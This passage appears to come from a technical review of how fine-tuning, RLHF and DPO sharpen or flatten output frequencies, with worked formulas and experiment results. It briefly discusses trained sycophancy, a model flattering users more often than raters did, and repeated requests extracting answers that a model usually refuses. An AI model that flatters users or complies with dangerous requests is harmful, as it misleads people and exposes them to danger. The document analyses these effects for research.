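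Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out the general version of this in *Data Feedback Loops*. They imagined a dataset of indistinguishable photographs of healthcare workers, with two labeled "nurse" for every one labeled "doctor". A model that always gives the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, and its labels then enter the next dataset, whereas a model that samples its labels keeps the ratio at two to one. They proved that if each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and people supply a share s of the new examples, the total drift never exceeds δ/s.

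Their experiments mostly fit this. In one, about 70 percent of the people in the selected image categories were labeled female, but the first model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds in which the latest model labeled 80 percent of the new images, that rate rose to 97 percent. It still reached 95 percent when the model labeled only half of the new images. By contrast, an image classifier trained on data that were 50 percent dogs drifted by less than one point over 90 rounds. It also output only its most likely label, but Nakkiran and Bansal had found that this kind of classifier reproduces label frequencies across images.

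Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentence completions, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most likely completion.

### Later feedback experiments

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared sampling settings over nine rounds of training on model-generated text. It measured variety with a score that falls when a text repeats its own phrases; human text scored 89. For SmolLM2, a small open model, the score fell from 83 to 24 at T = 0.9 but stayed at about 91 at T = 1. If the behavior depended on a single token, nine rounds at T = 0.9 would raise its rate only from 70 to 90 percent, so the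 drop in variety was probably larger than temperature alone would cause.

GPT-2 collapsed in the same way at T = 0.9. At T = 1 its text became more varied than human text, but its similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 on a 100-point scale. Sampling at T = 1 does not suppress a model's unlikely mistakes, and a weak model makes many of them.

Some of the fast collapse in this literature may be an artifact of reusing a random seed. Liu and Han found in *Break Step* (2026) that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can give every request in a batch the same random draws, and a fixed seed repeats those draws in every generation. When they changed the seed each generation, or gave each request its own, two models that had been quickly losing variety stayed close to their starting level through the third generation.

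Repeated training on synthetic text can also increase social biases. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured gender bias in predicting people's occupations. The bias stayed between about 11 and 13 points over repeated training on human text, but reached as much as 20 points on synthetic text.

The most direct test of whether behaviors intensify is more reassuring about SFT. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on the outputs of the latest one. With enough data, one trait held steady for 20 rounds. Most others persisted or faded. When a trait did grow, the result was fragile. Superstitious optimism increased with 24 initial examples but faded with 26, and the most optimistic model wrote little except lucky emojis. When the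 training data was free-form documents instead of chat responses, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. The scores measure how strongly a response shows the trait, not how often the trait appears, so they can't give a value of k. Still, if every round sharpened the trait, many more scores should have risen.

With DPO, the traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model and treated its latest outputs as the preferred ones, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. The formula for the DPO optimum suggests that this is because each round multiplies the odds of the preferred behavior relative to the reference model. In the continuing runs, the reference was the previous round's model, so the penalty for moving away from it no longer kept the model close to the original.

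## Training methods that aim at a chosen frequency, and when one is wanted

A developer who needs a behavior to occur at a particular rate can train for that rate instead of adjusting the temperature afterward. These methods also help distinguish between explanations for lost variety, because if changing one part of training restores a frequency, that part probably contributed to the loss.

### Training on random numbers

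Baldelli and colleagues taught 12 open models to draw numbers from stated distributions, and compared two ways of doing so. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. The training set had 1,988 prompts from 24 families of distributions, and the researchers kept 12 other families for testing. Some were closely related to the training families, but others were quite new, such as a distribution with four separate peaks.

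With *soft targets*, the model learns the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the correct probabilities are 20 percent for "10", 50 percent for "12" and 30 percent for "20", and each digit is a token. The target for the first digit is 70 percent "1" and 30 percent "2". After a "1", the target is 29 percent "0" and 71 percent "2". Training minimizes the KL divergence between these targets and the model's own probabilities.

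With *hard targets*, the researchers drew an answer at random and trained on it with ordinary cross-entropy, as in SFT. A single flip of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time gives a data rate of either 0 or 100 percent, and repeating that flip only makes it easier to memorize. The researchers therefore made 16 fresh draws per prompt in each of two epochs. For the same coin, the share of heads in 32 draws has a standard error of about 8 points, and similar prompts help average out the remaining error. The researchers varied how the draws were spread over the epochs but always used 32 in total, so their results don't show how few would be enough.

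Error is the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to fit the target, divided by the width of the target's middle 90 percent. For a choice between 0 and 1, an error of 0.10 would mean a rate that is off by 10 percentage points. Across the 12 models, the error fell by a median factor of two to four, both on the new families and on new settings of the old ones. The table lists errors on the new families and accuracy on 100 grade-school math problems for four of the models.

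| Model | Error before | Soft | Hard | Math before | Soft | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 62% | 2% | 3% |

Soft and hard targets worked about equally well, although hard targets took roughly ten times as many training steps. When training with soft targets ran for a similar number of steps, the results were statistically indistinguishable. So the one-token targets of ordinary SFT don't by themselves stop a model from learning a frequency.

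The choice of training data seems to matter more. Baldelli and colleagues also tested an earlier method that has the same optimum as soft targets but trains only on lists of equally likely answers. The KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities and the targets was 2.7 to 5.7 times as large as with soft targets, even though the earlier method used about seven times as many training steps.

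Treutlein and colleagues also showed models both outcomes for every prompt in their coin-flip experiment, and those models still overshot. But they had to infer the rates of four coins, whereas the models here were given the distribution in the prompt and trained on nearly 2,000 distributions. Comparing the two experiments therefore doesn't explain why the coin-flip models overshot.

### What transfers, and what it costs

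The training also affected answers to requests that don't mention a distribution. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 102 prompts that asked for things like a random city or animal. For Qwen3 14B, the share of distinct answers rose from 11 percent to 49 percent with soft targets and 36 percent with hard ones. This share rose for eight of the 12 models, but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

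More variety wasn't always useful. When asked to recommend a car, GPT-OSS 20B suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist. The researchers also asked for medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Soft targets brought Qwen3 14B closer to an even spread, reducing its distance from 28 to 18 points, but they cut the share of GPT-OSS 20B's questions with a usable format from 100 to 21 percent.

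Arithmetic performance declined the most consistently. Under strict scoring, the average grade-school math score across all 12 models fell from 49 percent to 32 percent with soft targets and to 41 percent with hard ones. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning teaches models to skip the reasoning they need for math. If so, mixing in examples with reasoning might prevent much of the loss.

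They also point out that when someone can write the distribution down, an ordinary random-number generator uses less compute and samples from it exactly. The training is more useful for requests like "name a random city", where listing every valid answer is impractical.

### Matching the raters

For preference fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues proposed an early remedy in 2024 called preference matching RLHF. They start from a case where 51 percent of raters prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. The reward for the first response is only slightly higher, but a model that simply maximizes reward will always produce it.

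They define a model as preference matching if the probability of each response y is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. With two responses and Bradley–Terry rewards, this gives 51 percent and 49 percent.

The researchers then looked for a term R that depends only on the response's probability and makes this the optimum. Training would maximize the average of r(y) + R(π(y)). At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each probability has to be the same for every response, so

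r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant

For a preference-matching model, r(y) equals ln π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R + π·R′ = −ln π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π·R, so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the average whatever the model does. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so training should maximize the reward plus exactly 1 times the entropy, without a reference model.

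In practice, this produced unreadable text. Perplexity reached 2,344 for a small model, OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This is probably because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading its probability over them. Suppose a sensible response has a reward 10 points higher than any nonsensical one. It is then about 22,000 times as likely as each of them, but OPT's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, so the nonsensical ones together are still far more likely.

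Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept the usual penalty elsewhere. To test this version, they generated pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, an improvement of about 29 percent, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, or 41 percent.

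These are real improvements, but the models were still far from matching the raters' preference rates. If raters preferred one answer 70 percent of the time, even a model that always gave the other answer would have a divergence of only 1.20. One reason is that the probability of a response shrinks with its length, so one response in a pair is often vastly more likely than the other. The Llama model also had somewhat higher perplexity (5.64 instead of 4.82) and gave responses more than twice as long.

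### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. They use the fact that the KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the model writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) measures the model's own variety. Standard training gives both the same weight β. Soft preference learning gives them separate weights and maximizes

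average reward + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

For two responses, the optimum is

q / (1 − q) = (h / (1 − h))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

where p is the hedged answer's win rate, h is the reference model's hedging rate and q is the trained model's. Setting α = β recovers the standard formula. Setting α = 1 leaves the raters' odds unchanged, and if the reference model is uniform (h = 50 percent), the first factor is 1 and q equals p. The table gives the trained model's hedging rate for a win rate of 70 percent and β = 0.1.

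| Entropy weight α | Reference hedges 30% | Reference hedges 50% | Reference hedges 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.95% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 70% | 71.7% |

In the bottom row, the reference model barely affects the rate. Raising β to 1 in the standard method would also avoid sharpening the raters' odds, but the reference model would then have its full effect on the rate.

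However, proportional output applies only to individual responses, not to behaviors. Suppose there are seven hedged wordings and one flat answer, and each hedged wording beats the flat answer 70 percent of the time. With α = 1 and a reference model that is uniform over the eight responses, the trained model hedges 94 percent of the time because there are more ways to hedge.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature on whole responses. Unlike ordinary temperature, it never changes which of two responses is more likely. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the HH-RLHF preference data with β = 0.1 and raised this ratio from 1 to 11. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than a DPO model sampled at higher ordinary temperatures in all nine pairings of three variety measures with three quality measures. Against other sampling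 methods, such as top-p, it did better in six. Its quality also declined as the ratio rose, but its output never became mostly nonsense.

Standard DPO did best on easy and medium math problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On hard grade-school math problems with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning did 10 percent better than standard DPO and 4 percent better than DPO at a higher temperature. It also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, even compared with the SFT model it started from, without reducing accuracy.

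These experiments measure variety, accuracy and calibration, so they don't show that a 70 percent preference in the training data comes out as 70 percent in the model's outputs. They support the view that the small weight on entropy causes much of the collapse, since raising that weight alone restored variety. The best results in these experiments, however, came from values of α between β and 1, not from full proportionality.

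### Keeping the variety of the base model

Springer and colleagues devised annotation-anchored training, which aims at the frequencies of the pretraining text rather than those of narrow fine-tuning data. During pretraining, short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" precede each passage, so the model learns to predict what a text will be about before writing it. Fine-tuning examples also have tags, but the developers leave them out of the loss, so the model learns how to respond given the tags without direct pressure to change which tags it chooses. In use, the model first writes tags and then a response that fits them.

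The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the variety of their stories as an entropy.

| Parameters | Base model | After standard SFT | After anchored training | Ratio of the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 3.7 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 6.5 |

Springer and colleagues report the sixfold smaller loss of variety for the largest model. At every model size, average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point and a half of standard SFT. However, the method brought little benefit without the tags in pretraining, so developers can't simply add it to an existing model.

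They also tested their diagnosis directly by fine-tuning on about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard SFT, the variety of the model's topics followed the variety in the data. With anchored training, the model's variety depended much less on the data. This is good evidence that SFT copies the narrowness of its data, but because the topics were evenly spread, the test can't show whether SFT would exaggerate a majority.

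### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target distribution of reinforcement learning. Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward, but the reference model gives one nine times as often as the other. Standard training would keep that ratio. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation, uses the common answer as an anchor and raises the reward of the rarer one. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, makes the two equally likely at the optimum. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without reducing quality.

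*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward. Rewards of 7 and 3 would then give a 70/30 split, and the KL penalty would be needed only to keep the model close to the reference model.

### Noise or opinion

Whether a developer should want a model to match its raters depends first on why the raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate for HH-RLHF, which is best treated as rough because Xiao and colleagues attribute the same figure to a different study. If the disagreement comes from independent mistakes by equally reliable raters, each rater picks the worse answer about a quarter of the time, and a model that matched them would too. But a majority of 11 such raters would be right 97 percent of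 the time, and sharpening has much the same effect as taking that vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their models got worse as α approached 1.

The same 37 percent could also come from two groups with firm but opposite tastes, in which case there is no error to remove. Showing raters the same pairs again could distinguish the two explanations. Raters with settled tastes will nearly always repeat their choices, but if the disagreement is random, they will do so only 63 percent of the time, no more often than they agree with someone else.

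Sharpening is also harmful when many raters make the same mistake. If 60 percent of them prefer an answer that flatters the user over one that corrects an error, a matched model will flatter 60 percent of the time, while standard training at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 98 percent.

### When only one response will do

For some prompts, any mixture of responses is a failure. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95 percent of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt is independent. At a refusal rate of 99.98 percent, the chance is 0.4 percent. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit on their method, and want matching only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion.

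The case for sharpening is weaker than this example suggests, because a developer can also fix the data. If every training response to such requests is a refusal, a model that matches its data will always refuse. Sharpening also makes wrong responses more frequent wherever they are the majority in the data. If 60 percent of the training responses to an unusual phrasing of such a request are compliant, raising the odds to the tenth power makes the model comply 98 percent of the time.

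### When several responses will do

When more than one response is acceptable, sharpening removes variety that people may want. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain would want to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 51 to 49, but it can't learn this from a model that nearly always names the more popular dish. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about synonyms. Raters may only slightly prefer one word to another, but a model that always picks the favorite across millions of documents can noticeably change how often people encounter each word.

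Variety also helps when a problem allows repeated attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40 percent use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A model that matches this split will almost certainly try coordinates at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, with an even reference model, the optimal model uses coordinates only 1.7 percent of the time, so it has a 24 percent chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts. But with a single attempt at an ordinary problem, the most likely method is usually the best choice, which fits their finding that standard DPO did better on easier problems.

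Even for questions of opinion, matching the population may not be the best way to serve one person. If 70 percent of people hold one view and the model gives that view in 70 percent of its responses, a user who asks once hears only one view and can't tell how common it is. The model could instead always describe both views and roughly how many people hold each, which would tell the user more.
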